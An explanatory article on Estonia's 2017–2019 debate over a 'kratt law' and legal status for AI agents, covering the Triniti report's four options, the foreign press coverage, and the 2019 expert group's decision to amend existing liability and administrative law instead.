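# Estonia's "kratt law" debate on legal status for AI agents, 2017–2019

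## How Estonia came to consider a law on AI agents, and how it was reported abroad

Between 2017 and 2019 the Estonian government considered a single law on artificial intelligence (AI) and a new legal status for AI agents, meaning robots and programs that act for their owners without step-by-step instruction. Officials called the planned law the kratt law (*kratiseadus*), after a servant creature in Estonian folklore. A legal analysis commissioned by the Government Office and dated 15 October 2017 set out four options, including a "robot-agent" that would be neither simply a thing nor a person. In May 2019 a government expert group led by Siim Sikkut, who ran the state's IT strategy, concluded that Estonia needed neither the law nor the status and proposed amending existing laws instead.

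### The kratt

In the folk tales, a kratt is a servant that its master builds from hay or old household tools. The master gives the Devil three drops of blood to bring it to life, and the kratt then fetches goods for the household, mostly by stealing them. According to Merirand's retelling in *Kratid*, a kratt carries out its orders to the letter and turns on its master if it runs out of work. Masters get rid of a kratt by ordering it to do something impossible, such as making a ladder out of bread, and the overworked creature catches fire.

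Officials used the kratt as a metaphor for "AI and its complexities", in the words of Invest in Estonia's 2018 page *AI and the Kratt momentum*. A kratt is useful, but it obeys literally and needs watching, and when it steals, people look for its master. In the Government of Estonia's press notice *Prime minister*, Prime Minister Jüri Ratas also used the name, describing a planned law on "human-algorithm relationships" that "we call" the kratt law.

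Outside the folk tales, "kratt" has had a narrower and a wider meaning. *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy* (March 2018), from the Government Office of Estonia, equated kratts with "fully autonomous information systems". AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) recorded the wider meaning that has lasted in Estonian policy, a practical application that uses AI for a specific function. Very few such applications are fully autonomous, so a "kratt" in a government document is usually much simpler than the robots of the 2017 debate.

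### The legal terms

Most of the argument concerned private law, the rules on property, contracts and compensation. A being or body with legal personality can hold rights and duties in its own name. Humans and companies both have it. When a bakery company borrows money, for example, the company itself owes the debt. A dog or a car has no legal personality, so it cannot own anything.

Estonian law distinguishes two kinds of legal capacity. Passive legal capacity (*õigusvõime*) is the ability to hold civil rights and duties. A newborn who inherits a flat, for example, owns it. According to the extracts from the 2017 analysis in Pihlakas (2018), *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted “kratiseaduse” raportist*, the law grants this capacity equally to every person, although a company cannot hold rights that fit only a human being, such as the right to marry. Active legal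 capacity (*teovõime*) is the ability to enter into valid transactions by one's own acts. The newborn lacks it, so someone else would have to sell the flat on the child's behalf.

The law can also limit active capacity without removing it, as it does for older children and for some adults with a guardian. A contract that such a person makes without the prior consent of a parent or guardian is void unless the parent or guardian later approves it. Purchases with pocket money are an exception, so a child whose parents have given them ten euros to spend freely can validly buy anything with it.

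People also act through representatives. A shop assistant who sells a loaf makes a contract between the customer and the shop owner, and the assistant is not a party to it. Companies can act only through representatives, since a human always has to sign for them. A vending machine also sells things, but its owner sets the goods and the price in advance, so it is easy to treat the machine as a tool for making the owner's offer. A program that chooses the seller and negotiates the price is harder to treat as just a tool.

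Three kinds of liability for damage matter here. Under fault liability, a person pays for damage caused by their carelessness, as when a cyclist reading a phone knocks down a pedestrian. Strict liability applies even when nobody was careless. Estonian law imposes it for a "source of greater danger" such as a motor vehicle, so a motorist whose brakes fail without warning still owes an injured pedestrian compensation, on the reasoning that whoever uses a dangerous thing for their own purposes carries the risk. Under product liability, the manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in a product. If a kettle's handle snaps and the water scalds someone, the injured person has to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them. The link is simple enough to prove with a handle, but Pihlakas's extracts from the analysis include critics who had pointed out that an ordinary consumer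 may struggle to prove it with driving software.

### The events of 2017

The first step of 2017 came on 16 February, when the European Parliament passed *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution calling on the European Commission to propose legislation on liability for robots. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. Members reasoned that existing rules work when harm can be traced to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. This becomes harder as robots make more decisions for themselves and are less like tools that someone controls. Members saw a similar difficulty in contract law, with machines that choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude deals.

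The resolution became famous for one clause, in which the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special status "in the long run". Under it, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The clause came last in a list of solutions that Parliament wanted the Commission to study, after compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a register linking each robot to its fund. In the same resolution, Parliament took the view that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human".

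Estonian lawyers knew the clause, but probably from an earlier draft. The passage that Pihlakas reproduces from the October analysis gives electronic persons separate rights and duties, including a duty to pay compensation, while the adopted text does not mention rights for them.

In Estonia, the debate began with self-driving cars. In autumn 2016 the Government Office set up an expert group on them under Pirko Konsa. The first result came on 2 March 2017, when the Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications announced in *Estonia Allowing a Number of Self-Driving Cars on the Streets Starting Today* (2017) that companies could test vehicles of levels 2 and 3, on an engineering scale of automation that runs up to 5, on public roads. Each test car had to have a driver, on board or at a remote control, who was responsible for the vehicle and could take over. Cars at levels 4 and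 5 can operate without that person, so responsibility can't simply be assigned to the driver. The group continued to work on responsibility, insurance, privacy and ethics for those levels.

Estonia passed a law on delivery robots sooner. Starship Technologies, which two of Skype's founders had started, was building six-wheeled robots that carry parcels along pavements. According to NJORD Law's *The Estonian start-up Starship Technologies delivery bots were given a green light*, the parliament's Economic Affairs Committee introduced a bill for them on 8 March, and parliament passed it by 86 votes to 0 on 14 June. Chain Store Age's *Delivery robots to invade this country* (2017) reported that Estonia was the first country in Europe to allow such robots on its pavements. The statute, the Riigikogu's *Liiklusseaduse muutmise seadus* (2017), amended the Traffic Act and came into force on 14 July.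 It limits the robots to six kilometres an hour and requires each one to carry an identification number and its user's name and telephone number.

The amendment defines the "user" as the person or company that has direct possession of the robot and runs it in traffic, so a customer waiting for a parcel is not a user. Only a human can be "driving", by changing the robot's speed or direction, on the spot or remotely. Driving also includes setting a route or destination for a robot that then travels alone, but "only to the extent that the self-driving delivery robot follows such instructions", in the English wording of Sõnaveeb's dictionary entry for *robotliikuri juhtimine*. By that definition, nobody is driving a robot that strays from its instructions, but the user still has duties of care. The user must also retain, for six months, a log that separates the driver's commands from the robot's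 unaided movements, which a court would want as evidence after a collision.

The amendment did not clearly make insurance compulsory, although the press suggested it did. NJORD Law wrote that users must have liability insurance, but the text that the Riigikogu passed contains no express duty to insure. It requires users to keep details of the robot's insurance and produce them on demand, so a duty to buy insurance would have to come from some other law. NJORD Law's summary also fails to distinguish the user from the driver. Both documents show, however, that Estonia allowed partly autonomous machines into traffic by making a human or a company responsible for each one, without creating a new legal status.

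The analysts working on self-driving cars noted that a driver remained responsible under existing law even while the car was driving itself, which they thought left drivers unprotected. One of their four options covered only motor vehicles, but they did not want Estonia to write new rules for every new machine. After feedback on the project, they gave most of their attention to rules for robots in general, with the self-driving car as one kind of "intelligent robot". Emerging Europe's *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots* quoted Marten Kaevats, the government's digital adviser, as saying, "Self-driving vehicles are just robots on wheels." By then the list of things the law might cover had grown to include refrigerators, smart teddy bears, trading bots and Apple's voice assistant Siri.

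Officials opened the public discussion of a kratt law in September 2017. About a year later, Invest in Estonia reported that opinion leaned towards general liability rules for algorithms rather than separate rules for each sector. A legal status for algorithms "similar to companies" drew the most discussion.

### The case officials made

Kaevats's main argument was about who is responsible when a system acts with no human involved. In March 2018 he told the Government Office of Estonia that an AI's algorithms work as a "black box", so that even their creator is not always sure why they reached a decision, and that the familiar chain of cause and effect is missing. This makes it hard to prove that a programmer was careless or that a product was defective. It is a weaker argument for a new legal status, because strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, and a legislature can extend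 it to more machines without changing their legal status.

His other argument, in which the legal status matters more, concerned trade. "We intend to give representative rights to every AI," Kaevats told Emerging Europe, explaining that an owner's AI could then buy and sell goods and services on the owner's behalf. This right is a power to represent somebody, like the shop assistant's. It is convenient for the owner and protects the other party to the deal, who needs to know that the owner is bound. Kaevats added that this would come "with all the relevant duties and responsibilities", but did not say whether the owner or the machine would bear them.

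Sikkut talked more about opportunity. In Bloomberg's *Skype's Homeland Grapples With Dilemma of Robot as Legal Person*, he said that Estonia could be "one of the trail blazers" and that he knew of no other government preparing a robotics law. He hoped to have the rules in place "within a couple of years". The following spring he gave a commercial reason for promoting AI in general, saying that developers were looking for a country with a favourable environment for building and testing their systems. When Emerging Europe asked Kaevats whether the plan was also meant to polish Estonia's image as an IT country, he replied that the buzz was certainly good for Estonia. Both men were open about the promotional side of the project, which helps to explain why they were willing to discuss such an unfinished idea with foreign reporters.

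### What the foreign press reported

Bloomberg published its story on 10 October 2017, five days before the date on the legal analysis. Its reporter, Ott Ummelas, had interviewed Sikkut in Tallinn the previous Friday. Ummelas reported that the economy ministry was working on legislation about the status of AI in legal disputes, that the robot-agent was one proposal under consideration, and that the ministry still had to gather political support. He also wrote that Sikkut saw advantages in raising AI to the same level as natural and legal persons, which would go well beyond an in-between status. Bloomberg paraphrased Sikkut on this point rather than quoting him.

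The same story carried the best-known objection. Triniti, the law firm that had prepared a legal analysis for the ministry, said that giving robots personal rights and responsibilities "goes against Europe's humanist history of law". Bloomberg printed the remark without the reasoning behind it. An obvious reply is that companies are not human either, yet European law has long treated them as persons. The October analysis suggests an answer. It says that a natural person has that status because he or she is a human being, and that even a company can act only because a human represents it. On this view, people use corporate personality as a device, whereas a robot with rights of its own would have nobody behind it. The objection is serious against electronic persons but much weaker against a robot that merely represents its owner, and the analysis, as Pihlakas quotes it, expressly did not examine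 the creation of a new kind of person.

Other outlets then repeated the story, and the proposal came to sound more definite. The Independent reprinted it almost word for word the same afternoon, but its new headline, *Estonia plans to give robots legal recognition* (Ummelas, 2017), presented as a plan what Bloomberg had presented as a dilemma. *Estonia considering new legal status for artificial intelligence*, in the American Bar Association's magazine, the ABA Journal, was more careful and noted that political support was uncertain. *Estonia working on legislation to give robots and AI legal status*, in IBTimes UK, presented the same facts alongside material on military drones and a figure for how many Britons expected killer robots. None of the three added its own reporting from Estonia.

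On 30 October, Louw and Bracher (2017), two lawyers at the international firm Norton Rose Fulbright, published a short note titled *Artificial intelligence routed to gain juristic personality (Estonia)*. They wrote that Estonia "may become the first country in the world" to grant AI some form of juristic personality, another term for legal personality. They said the outcome was unclear, and closed with a joke about Siri having to pay for her blunders. Their facts closely follow Bloomberg's. Nothing in the note reflects the contents of the analysis, which had been public for two weeks by then.

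Emerging Europe did its own reporting for an undated article published some time after 16 October, interviewing Kaevats and Maarja Rannama of the Estonian ICT Cluster, an industry association. The article said the law should reach parliament by March 2019. It is also the least reliable account of the proposals. The "bill of rights" in its headline overstates them. The boldest of the four options would have given a robot limited legal capacity, passive, active or both, once its owner had registered it, and the drafters meant to recognise a robot's acts only in the interests of its owner or keeper. The article also said that all bots would take on "human" liabilities, but the drafters of the analysis saw no reason, in the foreseeable future, to make a robot answerable for damage or crime. Kaevats himself caused some of the confusion by telling the magazine that the "first full draft of the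 law" had come out on 16 October, when the document was a legal study with four alternative solutions. Few foreign readers could have checked, because the full text was still available only in Estonian when Pihlakas published his extracts in November 2018.

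## The October 2017 report and its four options for the legal status of robots

The title of the legal analysis behind the headlines translates as "Analysis for the introduction of SAE level 4 and 5 vehicles". Karmen Turk and Maarja Pild of the law firm Triniti wrote it. *Isejuhtiva sõiduki juhi deliktivastutus* (Gerontidi, 2020), a master's thesis on the liability of drivers of self-driving cars, cites the final report under their names and the firm's, and Triniti's page *Karmen Turk* lists Turk as a partner. The economy ministry's transport development department was the Government Office's partner on the project, which may be why Bloomberg named the ministry as the client. Triniti, which proposed the robot-agent, had also warned in Bloomberg's story against giving robots personal rights.

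Pihlakas chose extracts from Turk and Pild for their bearing on accountability and partly reworded them. In these extracts, Turk and Pild start from the principle that existing law is often adequate for new technology. They write that the state should regulate only as much as necessary, and that interpreting the current rules will often produce a fair result.

The October 2017 report used "robot" loosely. A robot needed some physical part, but a server was enough for a trading robot, and a microphone and speaker for Siri. An "intelligent robot" also had to collect and analyse data from its surroundings, learn, communicate and adapt its behaviour. These features closely match a list that Gerontidi reproduces from the European Parliament's February 2017 resolution.

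Turk and Pild proposed a shorter definition for the law itself. It covers a device or technology that can operate entirely without human control, determining its own actions and assessing their consequences based on outside information. It does not mention learning or a physical part. It also omits the sensors and cameras listed in the delivery-robot amendment, because Turk and Pild thought nobody could foresee how robots would gather information. The definition would probably cover an unsupervised trading program, even one that never learned anything, but it would exclude a surgical robot because a human takes part in its decisions.

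Gerontidi distinguishes between strong and weak autonomy. A strongly autonomous car could set its own goals and refuse a journey because it did not want to go, while a weakly autonomous car works out for itself how to make a journey that somebody ordered. Turk and Pild were writing about weak autonomy. They argued that a robot, however intelligent, exists to carry out a task that its manufacturer or keeper (its owner or possessor) has set.

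### The four options

The most far-reaching option was the robot-agent, which would acquire limited passive capacity, active capacity or both when registered. The rules on objects or persons would apply to it as needed. A robot without this capacity would remain an object and could count as a source of greater danger, which would make its possessor strictly liable.

Turk and Pild can hardly have meant that an owner escapes strict liability by registering the robot, though a strict reading of that last point could suggest it. They also denied that a robot could itself be liable, so an injured pedestrian would have lost the claim against the possessor without gaining one against the robot.

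A more cautious option would have kept the robot's legal status as a thing and changed the rules on consent. Under the Riigikogu's *General Part of the Civil Code Act* (2002), every transaction needs a declaration of intention, an expression of the wish to bring about a legal result. A customer makes one by putting a loaf on the counter and holding out a bank card. When a robot chooses the seller and the price, its owner may not know that there is a contract, so it is unclear what the owner has declared. Turk and Pild proposed rewording the rules so that an owner's consent to deals made through the robot would be valid, with the owner as the buyer and the robot only as the means of buying.

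In other respects, the law would treat such a robot much like an animal. In Estonia, the rules on things apply to animals unless a statute provides otherwise, so a farmer can sell or lease a cow, but other laws limit how the farmer may treat it. Legal scholars had two reasons for extending this approach to robots. First, an animal's keeper is liable without fault, and a similar rule for robots could cover damage that neither product liability nor strict liability for dangerous things covers. Second, rules against mistreating robots might protect human values and public morals, whether or not a robot can suffer.

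Turk and Pild saw limits to comparing robots with animals. Scholars had warned that a machine has no sensations or instincts and does not follow its own will as an animal does. The Civil Code also defines a "thing" as a physical object, so the analogy works only for a robot with hardware. It suits a delivery robot much better than a trading program on a rented server. The comparison also does not help with contracts, because animals can injure people but do not make agreements, so this option needed a separate rule on consent.

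The third option was a robotics act that gave robots no legal capacity. It would have defined the intelligent robot and set out the rights, duties and liability of manufacturers and keepers, but keepers could not have authorised robots to make declarations of intention. The report cited South Korea's 2008 act on intelligent robots as an example of a law aimed at clarity and innovation. That act defined intelligent robots, dealt with ethical questions and gave guidance on public spending. The remaining option would have adapted Estonian law for motor vehicles alone, leaving other uses of AI, such as in teddy bears and trading bots, under the general rules.

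In the extracts from the report's third chapter, its own proposals combine the two options that let robots make deals. A robot would qualify as a robot-agent only if somebody had registered it. It would also remain a thing that could be sold, hired and stored, and the animal analogy would cover its autonomous or self-learning side.

### How much a robot-agent could do

Turk and Pild took the limits on a robot-agent's capacity from the rules on children and on adults under guardianship, and described three ways of setting those limits.

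One way was guardianship with a list of permitted transactions. Estonian law presumes that an adult with a court-appointed guardian has limited capacity in the matters the guardian handles. The keeper would likewise be the robot's guardian in every matter where it had no right to make contracts. A robot with "spare parts" on its list could order a pump on its own but could not hire a van to collect it.

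Another option was to treat the robot as having limited capacity in every situation. The keeper would have to consent to each deal beforehand or approve it afterwards. Other parties could also perform their obligations to the robot, for example by delivering goods to it.

Under the "pocket-money rule", instead of consenting to each deal, the keeper would set aside a sum that the robot could spend on anything it covered. The Riigikogu's wording for children is stricter than the nickname suggests, because the child must fulfil the deal with the money provided. A child with ten euros who promises to pay twenty over two months is not covered.

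All three methods depend on information that the seller does not have. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is eight years old, but an online supplier has no way of knowing what a robot's keeper has allowed. Turk and Pild therefore wanted the list of transactions, the extent of the consent or the spending limit to appear in a register that anyone dealing with the robot could read in real time. They were worried that deals would remain uncertain while the seller waited to hear whether the keeper approved. An out-of-date register would not have solved this, because a keeper may remove an item from the list or withdraw consent shortly before an order, and every purchase reduces the spending allowance.

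Suppose a repair workshop registers a robot-agent and gives it €200 to spend freely. The robot orders a pump for €150 and pays at once. The purchase is valid because it is within the limit. Turk and Pild wanted robots to act in the name and interests of their keepers, so the contract binds the workshop and the supplier, whereas a child who bought the pump would be the buyer. The robot owes nothing and has €50 left. The register would need to show that €50, because a supplier who saw only the original €200 might accept an order for €180.

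The robot then orders a motor for €400, which is beyond its limit. If the workshop has not consented in advance, the contract is void, and the supplier cannot demand the €400 from the workshop or the robot. If the motor has already arrived, the workshop must return it, and the supplier must refund any money the robot has paid. The earlier purchase of the pump remains valid.

If the workshop later approves the order, the contract becomes valid and the workshop owes €400 for the motor. Under the rules for people with limited capacity, the supplier can ask for approval, and two weeks of silence counts as a refusal. A supplier who did not know about the limited capacity, and had no reason to know, can also withdraw before approval arrives. A public register would probably remove that right, since the supplier could have looked the robot up. The workshop could then use the two weeks to look for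 a cheaper motor. A sensible supplier would check the register first and refuse the order.

The other methods would give different results for the same two orders. If "spare parts" were on a list with no price limit, both contracts would bind the workshop immediately. If each purchase needed separate consent, neither contract would bind the workshop until it agreed, so a keeper would have to choose between convenience and protection from an expensive mistake.

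### Who would pay for damage

Turk and Pild rejected personhood for robots, convinced that it was neither necessary nor sensible, then or in the foreseeable future. They also rejected holding robots themselves liable, because they did not attribute to robots the abilities that liability requires. Under tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful damage), a wrongdoer must be able to understand that an act is unlawful. Under criminal law, a wrongdoer must be able to know society's norms and act on them.

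The October 2017 report also described an argument from criminal law scholarship that prosecuting robots makes no sense because they lack self-awareness. But companies lack self-awareness too, as the report acknowledged, and Estonian courts can still convict them. A better reason not to prosecute robots is that fining a robot with no property costs nobody anything, while a fine on a company costs its owners money.

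Turk and Pild wanted victims to have someone to hold responsible. They described a security program that learns to enter websites it classes as dangerous and destroy suspicious software there, even though that software is other people's property. It is hard to blame the owner if nobody could have foreseen this, but owners would always be to blame if the law expected them to foresee every possible harm. Prosecutors could still pursue a person who deliberately used the program to commit a crime, as someone might use a dog. They might also have a case against an owner who had refused software updates when the result was foreseeable.

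Turk and Pild kept the existing rules on compensation, arguing that strict liability should also cover the risks of automation. Some Estonian legal writers thought that this would discourage people from buying self-driving cars, and that the law should perhaps exempt them because the possessor has no control over the driving. Turk and Pild replied that compulsory motor insurance would help society accept the risk. They admitted that it does not cover the possessor's own losses, for which they suggested voluntary insurance and then a claim against the manufacturer.

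The report defended product liability in similar terms against the objection that it would slow innovation. It argued that even careful developers cannot rule out software errors, but people may still reasonably expect a safe product. The manufacturer should therefore pay when a programming error causes a crash, especially where the possessor and the insurer do not cover all the damage.

An injured person may need an expert to prove a defect in driving software, and the report had no such ready answer to this difficulty. A "black box" in the car could record what happened, but the report left open who would own the data and when a manufacturer would have to hand it over. It called on the state to encourage agreed technical standards and warned that courts would need new expertise. Open-source software would complicate matters because many people may have written parts of the same program.

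Learned behaviour makes a defect harder to identify. In one of the authors' examples, a car approaches a junction, detects another vehicle and does not stop, because earlier experience has led it to conclude that it has right of way. Every component may have worked as designed. An injured person could argue that nobody expects a safe car to drive through a junction like that. Some scholars argued that the existing rules on strict and product liability could still apply. Insurers would have a similar problem, the authors noted, because records of past accidents are of little use in assessing software that changes after each one.

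Registering the car as a robot-agent would not fill these gaps. The injured person would still need the same logs and expert. A register entry might help find the keeper, but an ordinary vehicle register can do that too. The robot-agent was mainly a solution for contracts, although the public case for it relied heavily on accidents.

### Whether a robot-agent would be a person

Turk and Pild's position that a robot-agent would not be a new kind of person is hard to defend, because the option allows passive legal capacity. According to Pihlakas's extracts, they described persons in civil law as subjects that can have rights and duties and be parties to legal relationships. A robot with passive capacity would fit that description, at least within the limits of that capacity. They also noted that legal writers had called such a robot both an "electronic person" and an "agent".

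Under the Riigikogu's Act, a private company acquires passive legal capacity when it enters the register, and a robot-agent would acquire its capacity in the same way. The main difference would be that the robot's capacity was limited, but it would still be able to hold rights, and the capacity of companies has limits too.

The best argument for the report's position is that Estonian law already allows some legal capacity before full legal personhood. In certain cases a foetus has passive legal capacity from conception, provided that the child is born alive. A legislature could therefore give a robot a few specific rights without full personhood. But the foetus has this capacity for the sake of the human being who will later hold the rights, and a robot will not become a human being.

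Giving a robot-agent only active capacity would avoid most of the difficulty. In the workshop example, the €200 and the pump would belong to the workshop throughout, and the robot would only make deals on its behalf. Existing law defines active capacity for human beings, so parliament would still have to write a new rule, but not create a new holder of rights. This would be close to the cautious option based on the owner's consent, with a register added.

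With passive capacity, the robot could own the money and the pump. If the workshop went bankrupt, its creditors could sell the robot as a thing, but it is not obvious that they could also take the robot's €50. By default, the law applies the rules on things to animals. A robot-agent would have no such default, and a court would have to decide each time whether to apply the rules on things or those on persons. The robot-agent option could therefore avoid creating a person only by leaving out passive capacity, and the report does not show why a robot that only acts for its keeper would need it.

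### "Rights for robots" and the "first full draft"

The robot-agent option gives some basis to the claim that Estonia planned rights for robots. IBTimes UK's description of a status between legal personality and property fits it well, and passive capacity would have let a robot hold at least some rights. But it was one of four options, and the report put people's interests first even on free speech. The question there, at least at first, was whether people had a right to receive information from robots, which the report treated as more important than a robot's own right to express itself.

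Kaevats's claim to Emerging Europe that there was a "first full draft" also had some basis. The extracts contain definitions ready for a statute, including one that makes a person or a robot the "operator" of a car when nobody is in the driver's seat. Turk (2019), in the March 2019 conference slides *Isejuhtivad sõidukid & kindlustus*, still used a similar definition and added the operator to the Traffic Act's description of driving.

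These are pieces of draft legislation, and Pihlakas may have left out others. On the central question of contracts, however, the report proposed only that the legislature reword the rules on declarations of intention. In the same Emerging Europe article, Maarja Rannama of the Estonian ICT Cluster more accurately described the report as a basis for pursuing legislation. Before anyone could write a full bill, the government would have had to choose among four options that differed on whether a robot should have any legal capacity.

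## Why the 2018–2019 expert group rejected legal status and a separate AI law

On 27 March 2018 the Government Office of Estonia announced an expert group to write the missing bill, which would allow kratts "in all areas of life". The group had until April 2019 to prepare it and to draw up a national AI strategy. Sikkut chaired the group and Kaevats was a member. Both had argued in the foreign press the year before for new rules on AI, and a legal status was still under consideration in 2018. Invest in Estonia described a status "similar to companies" as one of the more "future-proof" ways to keep AI innovation going, and expected a bill in parliament by June 2019.

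The expert group published its report in May 2019 under the English name Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019). It concluded that Estonia needed neither legal status for AI agents nor a separate AI law, and proposed a list of amendments to existing laws instead. In his foreword, Sikkut wrote about testing AI widely and building skills, but did not mention legal status.

### The legal study

The taskforce drew on a legal study that the Government Office had put out to tender in October 2018. Tallinn University of Technology carried it out with the law firm Tehver and Partners between December 2018 and April 2019. *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* ("How to live with kratts?") (Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe, 2019) describes the three parts of the work. The researchers first searched existing law for problems with introducing and using AI. They then assessed the impact of possible changes and forecast problems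 that might arise later. Finally, they worked on a statement of intent for a possible bill, the document Estonian ministries usually begin a new law with.

The expert group interviewed officials, funding bodies, and companies that built or used kratts, and compared the laws of countries with a similar social order. It also checked its ideas against EU law to avoid duplicating it. This is a reasonable way to find gaps in the law, but it cannot show how often those gaps cause trouble.

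In 2019, the taskforce counted only 16 AI systems in use or on trial in the public sector, including one that checked whether farmers had mowed their meadows. None of them made decisions independently.

The legal working group included university lawyers, ministry officials and people from technology companies, among them Pihlakas. Neither Turk nor Pild, who had proposed the robot-agent, is on the published list of members.

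### The case against a status and a single law

The taskforce's main premise was that kratts are human tools and will remain so for the foreseeable future. A kratt performs a task a human has set, so it directly or indirectly expresses that human's intention. The taskforce held that this was true even of a kratt that seems to have a lot of freedom. For example, if a trading program chooses which shares to buy, the purchase still carries out its owner's wish to invest.

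The premise would not hold for a "super agent", an artificial agent that operates independently and has its own intentions, but the taskforce knew of no such agent. Kerikmäe and colleagues accepted that such a "superkratt" was possible in theory, but not at present or in the near future, and saw no need to regulate it yet.

The taskforce also argued that a legal status for an AI agent would create "illusionary legal certainty" and would not solve the problem of liability. It probably meant that an injured person would know whom to sue but might find that the defendant had no money. The taskforce also saw no need for a central register of autonomous systems, without which the robot-agent could hardly have worked. It thought a register would be premature regulation and that developers could use open standards and exchange information instead.

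These arguments support the taskforce's conclusion that the foundations of Estonian law could stay as they were, but they are less convincing as reasons against a single kratt law. Estonia has a Traffic Act for cars, which are also tools. One of the four options from 2017 was a robotics act that gave robots no legal capacity, and someone who regards every robot as a tool could support it.

Nyman-Metcalf, who had belonged to the legal working group, gave better reasons in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, recalling that the study found the issues too disparate for one law and much of the technology too undeveloped to regulate meaningfully. The first reason is strong, because a rule about signatures on official documents has little in common with a rule about proving defects in a product, and lawyers would look for them in different statutes.

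Some lawyers still wanted a dedicated law for the public sector. One was Pilving, a Supreme Court judge, who called for a law on the state's own kratts in *Kratid võimu juures* ("Kratts in power", 2023). Pilving wanted a minister or higher authority to authorise a kratt, and a statutory basis for any kratt that interferes heavily with people's rights. But Pilving also thought that a kratt must not be treated as a person, and held the authority using it responsible. The Estonian debate had often confused the question of a dedicated law with the separate question of legal status.

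### The proposed amendments

The most important amendment would attribute a kratt's actions to the public body that used it for a public task. The body could not escape liability by blaming the developer or faulty data. If it had not done enough before and during use to make sure the kratt worked properly, the law would treat the damage as wrongfully caused.

The taskforce wanted a similar rule for private life, under which a kratt's actions would count as those of the person or company using it. Kerikmäe and colleagues wrote more cautiously that such a general rule deserved consideration. They thought attribution would increase people's trust in the state and in the use of kratts.

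For compensation, the taskforce relied mainly on the Law of Obligations Act, which covers sources of greater danger in section 1056 and defective products in section 1061. Its guiding principle was that whoever benefits from self-learning software should bear the risks, even if the software is unpredictable. But it did not want to class all software as dangerous, so courts would decide case by case whether strict liability applied. The best candidates were sensitive uses that could kill or permanently injure people, such as digital medicine and service robots.

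Users could insure themselves against this liability, and the law might require them to. Kerikmäe and colleagues reported that the study had weighed the merits of insurance and found mainly that it reduces risk and encourages innovation. In a 2025 article on autonomous vehicles, Luik likewise preferred adapting existing insurance rules to creating a parallel compensation system.

The criminal law amendment concerned crimes a person commits through an instrument. For example, someone who sends poison by an unsuspecting courier is guilty of the poisoning. Kerikmäe and colleagues explained that under the existing rule only a human could be the instrument, and proposed extending the rule to kratts. If a company used the kratt, the crime would count as the act of both the company and the manager or other representative with the most direct control.

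This would cover a fraudster who uses a program to trick pensioners. It would help less with a kratt that learns bad behaviour by itself, because nobody is then using it to commit a crime. The working group had discussed this problem at length. The taskforce also wanted to make it an offence to create a kratt that endangers property or the environment, which might cover some of these cases.

On product liability, the taskforce agreed with the earlier critics that consumers might find it technically impossible to prove their claims. It recommended reviewing the burden of proof, but otherwise preferred to wait for guidance it expected from the European Commission in mid-2019.

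Other amendments would have made kratts easier to use. Estonian administrative law was often written on the assumption that a human would act, for example by signing a document. The taskforce wanted to drop such requirements wherever people's rights did not depend on them. It pointed out that the law had allowed automation in the fast-track procedure for payment orders since 2014. Kerikmäe and colleagues added that anyone who wanted a review of a kratt's decision should always be able to take it to a human in the end.

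### An injury under the proposed rules

Suppose a shopping centre uses a self-learning robot to clean its floors. Over several weeks, the robot learns to finish sooner by cutting close around corners. It then knocks over a visitor, who breaks a wrist. The centre has installed every software update, and nobody has complained about the robot before.

The visitor could claim that the centre was careless. *Delictual Liability for Damage Caused by Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Liivak and Lahe, 2018) explains how Estonian law handles such claims. A court considers whether an act caused the damage, then whether the act was unlawful, and then whether the defendant was at fault. The law presumes negligence, so the defendant has to disprove it.

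Liivak and Lahe pointed out that a person riding in a fully autonomous car may not have actively done anything. Someone injured by the car would then need to show a breach of the general duty to keep others safe. An owner might breach it by neglecting software updates or ignoring known errors, but they thought the duty should not usually demand much more than that.

Attribution would help the visitor with the early steps of the claim, because the collision would count as the centre's act, and an act that injures someone's health is normally unlawful. But attribution would not settle whether the centre was at fault. The centre could show that it had looked after the robot properly, and the visitor would probably lose.

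Strict liability would be a better basis for the claim. If the court decided that the robot was a source of greater danger, the centre would have to pay even though it had done nothing wrong. Its only defence would be force majeure, an overwhelming outside event. After paying, the centre could try to recover the money from the manufacturer. But the visitor would have to persuade the court that a floor-cleaning robot is dangerous enough. The taskforce was thinking mainly of death and permanent injury, whereas a broken wrist usually heals.

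The visitor could also sue the manufacturer over a defect, and a lighter burden of proof would help. The manufacturer would still have a defence under section 1064 if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. That defence could be very useful if the robot learned the harmful behaviour later.

If the robot had been patrolling for the police instead of cleaning floors, the visitor would have a claim against the state. The police could not blame the developer, and they would be at fault if they had not tested and supervised the robot properly. If they had taken every sensible precaution, the visitor would have to rely on the State Liability Act's rules on damage from lawful acts, which provide compensation only in some cases.

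### Whether attribution is enough

Attribution works well for unforeseeable behaviour in contracts. If a workshop's robot unexpectedly orders a €400 motor, the order counts as the workshop's own and the supplier can demand payment. In accidents, as the cleaning robot example shows, attribution establishes whose act caused the harm but not whether that person was careless, and it is hardest to blame anyone for behaviour that was unforeseeable. The taskforce therefore needed strict liability to cover such cases, and left judges to decide how widely it should apply.

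It can also be unclear who the "user" is. The shopping centre may have hired a cleaning company, which may have leased the robot from a firm that updates the software every week. All of them benefit from the robot, and each controls some of what it does. If an attribution rule referred only to "the user", they would have to argue in court about which of them that was.

A legal status could have added two things. The first is a limit on what the machine may do in its owner's name. Under the pocket-money rule of 2017, the workshop would not have owed the €400, because the motor cost more than the robot's allowance. Attributing the robot's orders to its owner protects the supplier but leaves the owner exposed to orders like this one. The limit is therefore an advantage of the robot-agent, and the abridged English edition of the taskforce's report contains no equivalent. But a register of spending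 limits could work without legal status, just as a company can tell its suppliers which employees may place orders and for how much.

The other possible benefit is a cap on the owner's losses. If a robot had its own money and its own debts, as a company does, its owner would risk only what they had put into it. Officials who wanted to encourage innovation may have been drawn to a status "similar to companies" for this reason. However, owners can already get much the same protection by setting up a company to own and run the robot, under rules that courts and creditors know well.

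### Whether "tool" was a finding or an assumption

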